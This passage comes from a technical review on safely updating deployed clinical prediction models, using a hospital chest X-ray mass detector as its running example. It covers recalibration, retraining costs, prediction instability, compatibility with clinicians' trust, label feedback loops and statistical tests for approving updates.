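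They also prove limits on the damage. Call the average extra loss from updating, compared with leaving the model locked, the harm. After T patients, with d adjustable parameters, the harm of the basic method is at most on the order of

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d)

If we ignore constants, the bound for two parameters is about 0.0035 after the hospital's first 4,400 patients. For comparison, predicting a 5% risk of a mass for everybody gives an average loss of 0.20. With a million parameters, the bound is about 1, which offers no protection. After the first batch, the bound is about 0.24 even for two parameters, unless the engineer chooses a narrower prior that keeps the model closer to its original state.

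The method also worked with real records. Feng and colleagues used 108,002 hospital admissions to predict chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease diagnosed in 2.6% of them. Updates came in batches of 10, so roughly three-quarters of the batches would have contained no case. They measured calibration with an index for which zero is ideal:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration index |
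|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.53 |
| Bayesian recalibration | 0.906 | 0.69 |
| Refitting on all earlier data every 270 admissions | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian combination of locked and refitted models | 0.924 | 0.43 |

The study is unusually relevant to the hospital because the batches were small and the diagnosis was rare. But the study had more than 10,000 batches, while the hospital collects 220 in about its first year, and the predictors were factors such as age and smoking history rather than images.

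The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period. The updated model can be worse than the locked one for a while, as happened early in some simulations, and it can stay worse for a small group of patients. In one simulation with two patient groups, the average calibration index after recalibration was 0.66 for the smaller group and 0.20 for the larger. Adjusting for group membership improved the smaller group's index to 0.47 but worsened the larger group's to 0.27.

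### Updating only when the patients change

A hospital could also leave its model alone until something changes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this with records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Each day, a detector compared the model's predictions from the previous 14 days with those for earlier patients. If they differed more than chance would explain, the researchers updated the model.

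The trigger doesn't need diagnoses, so it can react before the outcomes are known. It worked best with a significance threshold of 0.01 and samples of 1,000 hospital stays. Updates worked best with data from the previous 60 days, at an interval of 120 days. The detector flagged a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and others when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests.

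Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updates did better than updates at fixed intervals and raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic. That figure is very unlikely to be correct. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model's would have had to be 0.56 or less, but the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the diagnosis groups they describe. Triggered updates may still have helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

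They found that longer training caused forgetting and overfitting, and they also warn of feedback loops between a model and its later training data. They note that regulations don't make clear what may change after a model is approved.

The hospital takes 50 days to collect 1,000 X-rays, so the detector would be slow. It could also miss a change in how images should be labeled, because the same X-rays would still produce the same predictions. For example, if radiologists adopted a new definition of a mass, the change would show up only in the labels.

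### Choosing how much of a network to retrain

For neural networks, there are further options between recalibration and full retraining. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, built a system that compares them on a small group of labelled patients from a new hospital. Each candidate combines a pretrained model, an amount of retraining, a way of weighting the patients and a choice of input data. The system trains each candidate on some of the patients and tests it on the rest, rotating until every patient has served as a test case. It then forms a weighted combination:

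final prediction = ρ × combined candidates + (1 − ρ) × default model

The reliability score ρ lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the number of patients with the outcome, how often the combination beats the default in resampled data, and whether the advantage survives the removal of any one of those patients. If the evidence is too weak for a comparison, ρ is zero and the default stays in place. The system also sets minimum numbers of positive patients, meaning those with the outcome:

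| Part retrained | Parameters changed | Minimum positive patients | Preferred number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen encoder | Head only | 4 | 4 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 197,121 | 4 | 8 |
| Last two blocks and head | 6.3 million | 4 | 8 |
| Whole network | 26.8 million | 4 | 20 |

An update based on fewer than the preferred number of cases must also pass a stricter statistical check. At one mass a day, the hospital would reach 20 masses in about a month of working days. These thresholds are far below the hundreds of cases recommended for refitting a regression model, partly because the updates are mainly meant to improve the AUROC, which is less demanding than estimating risks accurately.

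In one intensive-care dataset, with 32 positive and 32 negative patients for each task, AutoAdapt reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative. In a second dataset, with only one to six positive patients, it reached 0.88, compared with 0.59. The second result looks too good, because one of the tasks was predicting death and the patients available for adaptation included only one or two deaths, below the system's own minimum of four. AutoAdapt should have had little basis for departing from its default, yet its AUROC on that task was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best competitor. Wang and colleagues used both datasets to develop the method, and their choices during development probably explain part of the advantage.

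The more credible finding is that picking whichever candidate scores best on a few patients can be worse than using one fixed method. Even with 32 positive patients, the system's choice varied from sample to sample. The system adapts a model once, so there is no evidence yet on how it would behave if a hospital ran it after every batch.

### Whether full retraining costs too much

A trade-press article, *continual learning for medical image analysis*, lists the usual objections to retraining from scratch, which are extensive computation, long-term storage and repeated access to old data. Computation and storage are minor concerns at 20 X-rays a day. Training on 4,400 images would take about 47 minutes at the speed of the replay network in the colon-tissue study by Wu and colleagues.

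If the hospital retrained the model from scratch every evening for 220 days, each time on all the X-rays collected so far, the training would take about 87 hours in total. Continual training would take only a tiny fraction of that, but the time saved hardly matters when the computer is otherwise idle at night. After ten years, at 250 working days a year, the hospital would have 50,000 X-rays, and retraining on all of them once would still take only about nine hours. Storage isn't an obstacle either, since 4,400 X-rays at 10 to 20 megabytes each fit on a laptop.

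Retraining models of tabular data takes even less computation. In the COPD study, Feng and colleagues refitted an ensemble of decision trees about 400 times, and the whole experiment took around three hours on an ordinary processor. For regression models, Van Calster and colleagues expect the number of patients, rather than computing power, to limit the choice of update.

Computing costs do matter for a company that maintains separate models for a thousand hospitals, or for anyone retraining a large foundation model or a network for three-dimensional scans. Trying many settings in every round also multiplies the cost. A hospital can avoid much of this cost by retraining monthly and by starting each round from the same public encoder instead of random parameters. It would also have to decide whether to use a warm start, which may reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

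The argument about access to old data is much stronger. It holds when the hospital or an outside developer has to delete the images, and when the hospital has bought a model trained on another institution's patients and never had their records. Vergouwe and colleagues consider their procedure most useful in the second case, because the old coefficients are then the only available record of the original patients. Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024), in *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, suggest that models which update themselves may need their own rules on access to data for retraining.

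Even then, locking the network and recalibrating it is an alternative to continual training, and it requires no old images. If the network already ranks patients well and only its predicted risks are off, recalibration is the safer choice. If it still fails to recognise many masses, recalibration won't fix that, because a new intercept and slope only adjust the predicted risks. Continual training therefore makes most sense when the old images are unavailable and the network still has a lot to learn from new ones. The hospital with no archive is in that position in its first months if it must delete each day's X-rays. If it may keep them, retraining on the full collection is the better default.

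## How updates change patients' predictions and later data

Recalibration, continual training and full retraining all replace one version of the model with another. Even if the new version is exactly as accurate as the old one, it can give many patients a different risk. Suppose the hospital orders a CT scan when the predicted risk of a mass is at least 10%. An engineer runs both versions on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a mass:

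| Flagged by | Patients with a mass | Patients without a mass | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 36 | 89 | 125 |
| Old version only | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| New version only | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Neither version | 6 | 819 | 825 |

Each version flags 150 patients and finds 40 of the 50 masses, so both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%. Yet the update moves 50 patients, or 5%, across the threshold, which takes only a small change in a patient's prediction, such as from 11% to 9%. At 20 patients a day, one patient's CT scan each day depends on which version the hospital is running. The new version also misses four masses that the old one caught.

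Updates also make it harder to follow one patient over time. Suppose a model is updated between an inpatient's X-rays on Monday and Tuesday, and the predicted risk rises from 8% to 12%. The doctor can't tell whether the rise came from a change in the patient or from the update. The hospital can avoid this by running both X-rays through the same version of the model.

### How much a patient's risk depends on chance

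Some of these changes reflect real learning, and others depend only on which patients happened to be in the training data. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2022) uses bootstrapping to estimate the second kind. Riley and Collins recommend rebuilding the model at least 200 times, each time on a new sample drawn from the same patients, and comparing each patient's new predicted risks with the original one.

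The instability of one patient's prediction is then

average change = (1/B) × Σ |risk from bootstrap model b − original risk|

where the sum covers all B bootstrap models. Riley and Collins used data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days, and smaller random samples of them. These models all used the same seven predictors:

| Patients | Deaths | Type of model | Average change in a patient's risk |
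|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | Logistic regression | 3.2 percentage points |
| 752 | 53 | Lasso regression | 1.9 points |
| 752 | 53 | Random forest (many decision trees) | 4.4 points |
| 40,830 | 2,851 | Logistic regression | 0.3 points |

A change of 3.2 points is large when the average risk is 7%, and some patients' risks changed far more. In the sample of 300, the bootstrap models gave a patient with an original risk of 50% risks ranging from 10% to 80%. Recalibration did not help the random forest. Setting aside some of the 752 patients for recalibration raised the average change to 6.7 points, because fitting and recalibrating the model then each had less data.

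This instability can be present even when the AUROC changes little. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model from 500 of the same heart-attack patients, 35 of whom died, in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. The AUROC of the bootstrap models mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, but a patient whose predicted risk was 20% in the original model could get almost any risk from 0% to 80% in the others. With all 40,830 patients, the range was 15% to 25%. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, some patients given a 20% risk by the 500-patient model would have had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

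Neural networks tend to be less stable than regression models. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) compared a logistic regression with a two-layer network in simulations. Both were about 73% accurate when trained on 500 patients. But for patients with a true risk of 40–50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points with the regression and 49 with the network. With 5,000 training patients, the spans were 8 and 15 points.

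Miller and Blume also retrained the network on the same 500 patients, changing only its random starting parameters and the order of the examples. The predictions still spanned 14 points, less than a third of the 49-point span they found when the patients changed. In their abstract, they nevertheless describe the two effects as comparable.

They also measure how often decisions change. If a share q of the possible versions of the model would flag a patient, two randomly chosen versions disagree about that patient with a probability of about 2q(1 − q). If 80% of versions would flag the patient, the probability is about 32%.

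These experiments compare models built from separately drawn samples, whereas successive versions at the hospital can share most of their patients. For a quantity that behaves like an average, sharing reduces the typical chance difference between two versions by a factor of

√[(n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁)]

where n₁ is the number of patients behind the old version and n₂ the number behind the new one. If the hospital retrains at 4,000 patients and again at 4,400, the difference is about a fifth of what it would be with two separate samples. This is a further advantage of keeping the images. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead uses bootstrap samples during training to make a single model more stable.

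### When a more accurate update leads to worse decisions

Doctors who use a model for some time learn when to trust it. If the updated model makes errors in cases where the old version was reliable, they may accept those errors.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with paid online workers. The workers played a game in which a program judged whether objects were defective. They could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer themselves and earn nothing. The program was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares.

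A player who has learned the pattern accepts the program's answer for the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update raises the program's accuracy to 85%, but all its errors are now among the objects for which the player accepts its answer. Until the player notices, 65% of objects earn 4 cents each and 15% lose 16 cents each, so average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object even though the program is more accurate.

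In the experiment, Bansal and colleagues raised the program's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the update introduced new kinds of error, teams did worse than those with no update, because the players had to relearn when to trust the program. Teams did better when the update only removed errors.

The problem could be smaller in radiology than in the game, because a radiologist can see the X-ray and may notice a mistake, while the players could not judge the objects themselves. It could also be larger, because a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy, while the players found out at once whether an answer was right. If the hospital changes its model every evening, doctors may never have time to learn where a version fails.

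Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example with 1,000 patients, the old version correctly diagnoses 880 and both versions correctly diagnose 855, so the score is 855/880, or 97%. For patients with a mass, it is 36/40, or 90%. Like overall accuracy, the score depends mostly on the common diagnosis, so the hospital should calculate it separately for patients with a mass.

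They also trained models on 200 and then 5,000 examples. The AUROC of a logistic regression predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. That score is possible only if the old model was right in at most 62.5% of cases or the new model, at its threshold, was less accurate than the old one. Since most hospital patients survive, the thresholds probably explain part of the low score. A neural network trained on the same task scored 0.76.

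Compatibility can also be part of the training objective:

loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ discourages new errors but can reduce accuracy. Unlike ordinary distillation, this penalty doesn't reward the new model for copying the old one's mistakes.

### Compatibility without a threshold

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, developed a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Like the AUROC, it works on pairs of patients:

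rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly

In their example with 30 pairs, the old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly. The new version still ranks 25 of the original 26 correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%. Two models that each rank most pairs correctly must get some of the same pairs right, so compatibility has a minimum. If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, compatibility must be at least (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 0.81.

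Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on intensive-care records, using 1,000 patients to develop the original model for predicting hospital deaths and another 5,000 for the update. They repeated the experiment 40 times. Ordinary updates had a compatibility of 0.947, and updates trained partly for compatibility reached 0.966, which reduced the share of newly misranked pairs from 5.3% to 3.4%. AUROC was 0.009 lower with the compatibility-trained updates. This difference was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty interval included losses of up to 0.030.

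They did not test whether doctors make better decisions with a more compatible model. The measure also misses changes in calibration, because changing the intercept leaves every ranking the same. An update that changes nothing has perfect compatibility, so Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, also report the share of previously misranked pairs that an update corrects. The hospital should give corrections more weight in the first months, when the model is poor and doctors have little reason to trust it.

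### Updates that harm one group of patients

Siddappa and colleagues studied updates that add information available for only some patients. They used data from 78,475 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The original model used vital signs and other basic data, and the update added laboratory results. Each model flagged the 20% of visits it rated most likely to end in admission.

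The update caught more admitted patients overall, but only 4.2% of those who had no laboratory results yet. Retraining without the new data would have caught 18.8%. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Patients with results could now get higher scores, so they displaced patients without results from the list. Using separate thresholds for the two groups recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. The same problem could arise if the X-ray hospital added blood tests to its model.

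Instability can also differ between groups. In the lasso model built from 752 heart-attack patients, Riley and Collins found that predictions changed by an average of 2.7 percentage points for women and 1.7 for men. They did not consider this a serious concern, but a hospital with very few patients from one group could see a larger difference. Siddappa and colleagues cite a study by Bilionis and colleagues in which repeated retraining changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others.

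### How bias passes between batches

A skewed batch can also teach the model a false shortcut. Suppose that five of a day's 20 patients are too ill to leave their beds, so they are X-rayed on a portable machine. Three of these five have a mass, and none of the other 15 do. A model that fits this batch completely could give every patient with a portable X-ray a 60% risk of a mass and everybody else 0%. A few small training steps would move the model only part of the way toward these predictions.

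The shortcut affects new patients the next day (forward transfer of bias) and changes the model's predictions for portable X-rays from earlier batches (backward transfer). *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) found both kinds in experiments with everyday photographs, where the shortcut was whether an image was in colour. Methods that gave new learning more priority over old learning passed more bias back to the earlier task, while a method that froze the parameters used for that task passed none.

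Methods that limit forgetting can therefore preserve a bias as well as useful knowledge. If the three portable X-rays enter a class-balanced memory when it holds only ten images of masses, the model will keep training on them for months. A penalty on parameter changes also makes it harder for later batches to correct the shortcut.

For skin lesions, *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) removes the influence of a known confounder, a factor that creates a misleading link between image and diagnosis. In simplified form, the correction is

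corrected feature = feature − β × confounder

where β describes how strongly the feature depends on the confounder. The method updates its estimate of this dependence as data arrive. It improved backward transfer compared with an ordinary network, and it also reduced the confounder's influence when combined with elastic weight consolidation or learning without forgetting.

The hospital could use this method for the portable machine, because it can record whether each X-ray was taken on one, but not for a confounder that nobody has noticed. Removing too much can also discard real information, because patients who need a portable X-ray may have more effusions.

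### How a model changes its own training data

Once doctors use the model, its predictions can change the labels in later batches. In the example with 1,000 patients, the old version flags 110 people without a mass. If the radiologist sees these predictions first and wrongly accepts one in ten, the next training set has 11 false masses and the 50 real ones. The next version then learns to treat similar shadows as masses and flags more of them.

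The model also misses a mass in ten people, and a radiologist who agrees with it will label their X-rays as showing no mass. These errors are harder to find than false positives because patients the model flags get a CT scan that can correct the label, while patients it clears usually don't.

If a model predicts a future event, treatment can change whether that event happens. Suppose 100 patients have the same warning signs, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The model predicts a 40% risk for each of them, doctors treat everyone above 30%, and treatment reduces the number who deteriorate to 20. A model retrained on these patients predicts a 20% risk, so doctors stop treating similar patients and 40 of the next 100 deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how replacing a score that already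 guides treatment leads to miscalibration in this way.

The X-ray model mostly avoids this second loop, because treating a mass doesn't change whether it was on the original X-ray. The main danger for the hospital is that a radiologist will copy the model's answer.

### Simulations of feedback

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used 31,269 intensive-care records to simulate a model's errors being copied into the labels for its later updates. About 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the patient's label changed from survival to death. This could happen in reality if a false prediction led doctors to give only palliative care. The false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising with repeated updates when the doctor always trusted the model, but rose more slowly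 when the doctor was more sceptical.

In one of these experiments, the AUROC stayed stable while the false-positive rate rose. The model still ranked patients in much the same order but gave too many of them a high risk. In another, a model that kept learning did better than a locked one when the labels were correct, but worse when there was feedback.

Training on the newest batch alone was the worst way to update, because no older, correct labels offset the false ones. Refitting on only the past year's data also did badly. The false-positive rate rose most slowly when the original data stayed in the training set. The hospital with no archive can create comparable data by labelling its first few months of X-rays before anyone sees a prediction, but it loses this protection if it must delete that data.

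Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect cases, and found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. This would be a poor choice for the X-ray hospital because it would discard 40 of the 50 masses, leaving only the ten that the model missed and reducing masses from 5% to 1.2% of the training data. The simulation also assumed that every trusted false alarm produced a false label, which they describe as a worst case. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), they warn more generally that updates can amplify a model's errors.

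Preventing the outcomes a model predicts can also make later models perform worse. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. Doctors acted on some correct warnings and prevented the death in 5% of them. After one round of retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on patients. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

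That drop is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly cleared would die of neglect. If 10% of patients die, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, all among people with low predicted risks. Even if the model didn't change, those four deaths would lower the AUROC by about 0.02, several times as much as the prevented deaths would. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about neglect, and it may be weaker evidence about successful treatment than it seems.

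One model can also affect the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a second model to predict death. The second model's training data had 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented kidney injury, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the second model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital therefore has to know which other models its doctors use, even if it never updates its own.

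### When good performance hides harm

Feedback can make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital uses a model's predictions to treat only the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

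Suppose the two groups are equally large and the survival rates over six months are:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model ranks patients better after its use has shortened some of their lives. The change is visible in its calibration, because it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% of them survive. Retraining would remove this warning, because the next version would predict 20%, appear well calibrated and support the same harmful policy.

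A falling AUROC can also be a good sign. If doctors begin treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, the difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks, which lowers the AUROC. Updating the model to restore its AUROC could then undo the benefit.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed patients' outcomes. They call such a model useless for decisions, which goes too far. If it helped doctors avoid a treatment that didn't work, patients would have the same survival with fewer side effects.

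Doctors who trust a model too much can also delay the discovery that it is failing. In simulations, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found that this delay was substantial when the relationship between predictors and outcomes changed mainly for high-risk patients. Doctors treated nearly all of those patients, so there was little evidence of what would have happened without treatment.

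### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy for copied labels is to have the radiologist label each X-ray before seeing the model's output. The radiologist can then look at the prediction and change the clinical report if necessary. The hospital stores both readings and the time of each. It trains the model on the first reading, unless a CT scan or biopsy later provides a better label. This takes extra time, and the model can no longer speed up the first reading. If that takes too much time, a second radiologist could label a random sample of X-rays without seeing the predictions. The sample must include patients with negative predictions, because they rarely get a CT scan.

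Another option is to withhold predictions for a random group of patients, so that the model can't influence their care or labels. If the hospital does this for 10% of patients, or two a day, it has 440 such patients after 220 days, about 22 of them with a mass. That is too few to train a network but can reveal a large difference between labels made with and without the model. Withholding predictions is hard to justify ethically once there is good evidence that they help patients, so it is best done in the early months, when nobody knows whether they do.

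When treatment can change the outcome, the hospital also has to record who saw the prediction, what they did and when. A later model can then include treatment as an input and estimate each patient's risk without treatment. This works only if some similar patients went untreated and the records include the reasons the others were treated. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the data contain no direct evidence of what happens to such patients without treatment.

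A yes-or-no record of whether doctors acted on a prediction may not be enough. Vaid and colleagues tried adding this record as a model input and, separately, dropping the patients whose predictions doctors had acted on. Neither method fully repaired the retrained models, and specificity in particular stayed low. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, also suggests removing outcomes that treatment may have affected, but this excludes many of the high-risk patients whose data are most important for training the next version.

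## How to test each update with few cases

An update can move dozens of patients across a treatment threshold without improving the model, so the hospital has to test new versions before doctors rely on them. It can't train the model on the labelled patients it keeps for testing. In its first 220 days, the hospital sees about 220 masses. If it sets aside a fifth of its patients, it trains on about 176 masses and tests on about 44.

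Suppose a version detects 9 of the first 10 masses in the test set. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The model may miss two masses in five or one in 50. The number of masses needed for a given margin of error is

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points therefore takes 139 masses, or about 2,780 patients in 139 batches. If only a fifth of patients go into the test set, the hospital needs 695 batches, which take nearly three years of working days. The same 2,780 patients include about 2,640 without a mass, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 1.1 points. The hospital will find out much sooner if an update causes more false alarms than if it misses more masses.

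### Where the test patients come from

Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, holds no patients back from training. Each evening the engineer runs the current version on the new batch and records its predictions before training on it. *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019) combines this method with an AUROC calculated over a sliding window of recent cases, and notes that the method provides as large a test set as possible. Like recalibration, test-then-train evaluation also suits a hospital that must delete its images.

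The results from a single batch are extremely noisy, though. With one mass in the batch, the measured sensitivity is either 0% or 100%, and with no masses it can't be measured. Pooling 50 batches gives about 50 masses, but the predictions come from 50 different versions of the model. If sensitivity rose steadily from 40% to 80% across those versions, the pooled figure would be about 60%, well below the current version's. A pooled AUROC can also mislead. If Monday's batch has no masses, updating on it lowers Tuesday's scores, so Tuesday's masses may score below Monday's normal X-rays even if each version ranked its own patients perfectly.

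A fixed held-out set removes this problem, because every version is tested on the same patients. But the set becomes less representative as scanners and patients change, and repeated use gradually turns it into training data, because the engineer keeps the versions that happen to do well on it. A growing or regularly replaced set stays current, but a change in the results can come from the patients instead of the model. Naim and colleagues had this difficulty with their daily validation images.

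Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separate the two kinds of change by running both versions on both sets of patients. Imagine these accuracies at the hospital:

| | Last year's test patients | This year's test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 70% |
| New version | 74% | 78% |

Someone who tested each version only on its own year's patients would see a drop from 80% to 78%. The three measures are more informative:

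learning = new version on new patients − old version on new patients = 78 − 70 = 8 points

potential = old version on old patients − old version on new patients = 80 − 70 = 10 points

retention = new version on old patients = 74%

The old version scored ten points lower on the new patients than on last year's, and the update recovered eight of those points. The update also lost six points on last year's patients, which matters if similar patients still come to the hospital. With several earlier test sets, retention is a weighted average that gives older sets less weight.

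In one experiment, Burgon and colleagues trained an X-ray classifier while one patient population gradually replaced another, and updated only its last layer after the first release. Performance declined, but retention stayed stable and learning never reached potential, so the decline came from too little learning rather than from forgetting. Each test set had 150 patients with the disease and 150 without, and the hospital would need 150 batches to find 150 masses.

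All of these methods fail if the same patient appears in both the training and test data. Someone with a mass is likely to come back for more X-rays, so the overlap is worst for the diagnosis with the fewest cases. If the hospital keeps a held-out set, it should permanently assign each patient to training or testing, however many images they have. With test-then-train evaluation, it should leave returning patients out of the results.

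### Comparing two versions on the same patients

The hospital mostly needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one, which is an easier question than how good either of them is. Suppose both versions read the X-rays of the same 50 patients with a mass:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 36 | 7 |
| Old version misses | 1 | 6 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 86% to 74% in the 50 patients on whom both versions were tested. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the eight patients on whom the versions disagree, seven of whom were detected only by the old version. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would be (1 + 8)/2⁸, or 3.5%. If the same sensitivities had been measured on two separate groups of 50 patients, the probability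 would be about 6.5%, so the paired comparison gives stronger evidence from half as many patients.

The test still needs enough cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions were equally accurate, four disagreements would all go against the new one with probability 1/16, or 6.3%, so a result below 5% requires at least five. If the versions disagree on 16% of masses, as here, a month of 20 batches produces about three disagreements, so a monthly test could almost never reject an update, however bad it was.

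Failing to find harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes it, the test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, and the data have to refute this. For two equally sensitive versions, the approximate number of masses needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of masses on which the versions disagree / margin²

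The two constants allow a 5% chance of accepting an update that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally good. With a margin of five points, the test requires 396 masses at 16% disagreement and 99 at 4%. Small updates can be tested on far fewer masses than large ones, which is another reason to change little at a time.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same principle to reduce the number of labels needed. A patient for whom both versions give the same answer doesn't affect the difference in accuracy, whatever the correct diagnosis is. If two versions disagree on 1% of patients, we therefore know without any labels that their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared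 with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

The hospital would save on CT scans and second readings. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the two versions disagreed on only 50, so those 50 diagnoses most need confirming. But the guarantee for overall accuracy gives little assurance about masses, because disagreement on 1% of all patients could, at worst, affect a fifth of the masses. The basic guarantee also leaves out calibration, since two versions can both flag a patient while one predicts a 15% risk and the other 60%. Balachandran extends the guarantee to measures that change smoothly with the predicted risk.

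### When the same cases choose and judge an update

An engineer often trains several candidates and proposes the best one. Suppose ten candidates all have a true sensitivity of 80% and the engineer tests them on 50 masses. If their errors were independent, the best would appear to have a sensitivity of about 89% by luck. Real candidates share much of their training and make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

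Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this leads to a bad decision. For each accepted update, the study checked on separate data whether the new version really was better. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were not:

| Rule for accepting an update | 11 new datasets | 1,400 synthetic tasks | 12 clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement on the validation data | 19.1% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
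| McNemar's test on the data that chose the update | 12.0% | 34.8% | 0% |
| McNemar's test on other data | 8.9% | 26.0% | 0% |
| A third of the data held back for judging | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0% |
| BRIDGE | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% |

BRIDGE divides the labelled cases into three parts. It chooses an update using two of them, tests it on the third, and rotates so that each part is used once for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples. Testing on a single held-out third of the data was about as safe, but BRIDGE accepted more of the useful updates because it tested on every case.

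McNemar's test did badly even when separate data were used to choose and judge the update, so data reuse can't be the whole explanation. The test compares accuracy, but the study defined improvement by weighted F1 score for the first two columns. An update can improve one measure and worsen the other. The hospital should apply McNemar's test separately to patients with and without a mass, because a test of overall accuracy would mostly reflect normal X-rays.

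Small validation gains are the least trustworthy. Across Sunaryono's collections, 38% to 64% of accepted updates that gained up to half a point were not real improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points. Each decision used 1,000 to 2,430 labelled cases, which the hospital would need 50 to 122 batches to collect. With fewer cases, even a larger gain could easily be due to chance.

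The clinical results are less relevant than they look because the candidates were new thresholds and mixtures of models, not networks that had continued training. The original models flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, and the accepted updates raised the number flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting an unsuitable threshold.

### How small losses add up

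A test that works well once can fail over a series of updates. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Non-inferiority margins can also add up. If each version may be two points worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by 20 points even if each stays within the margin.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, because a series of drugs, each judged "not much worse" than the one before, can end with a poor drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them improved. They compared several approval policies in three situations:

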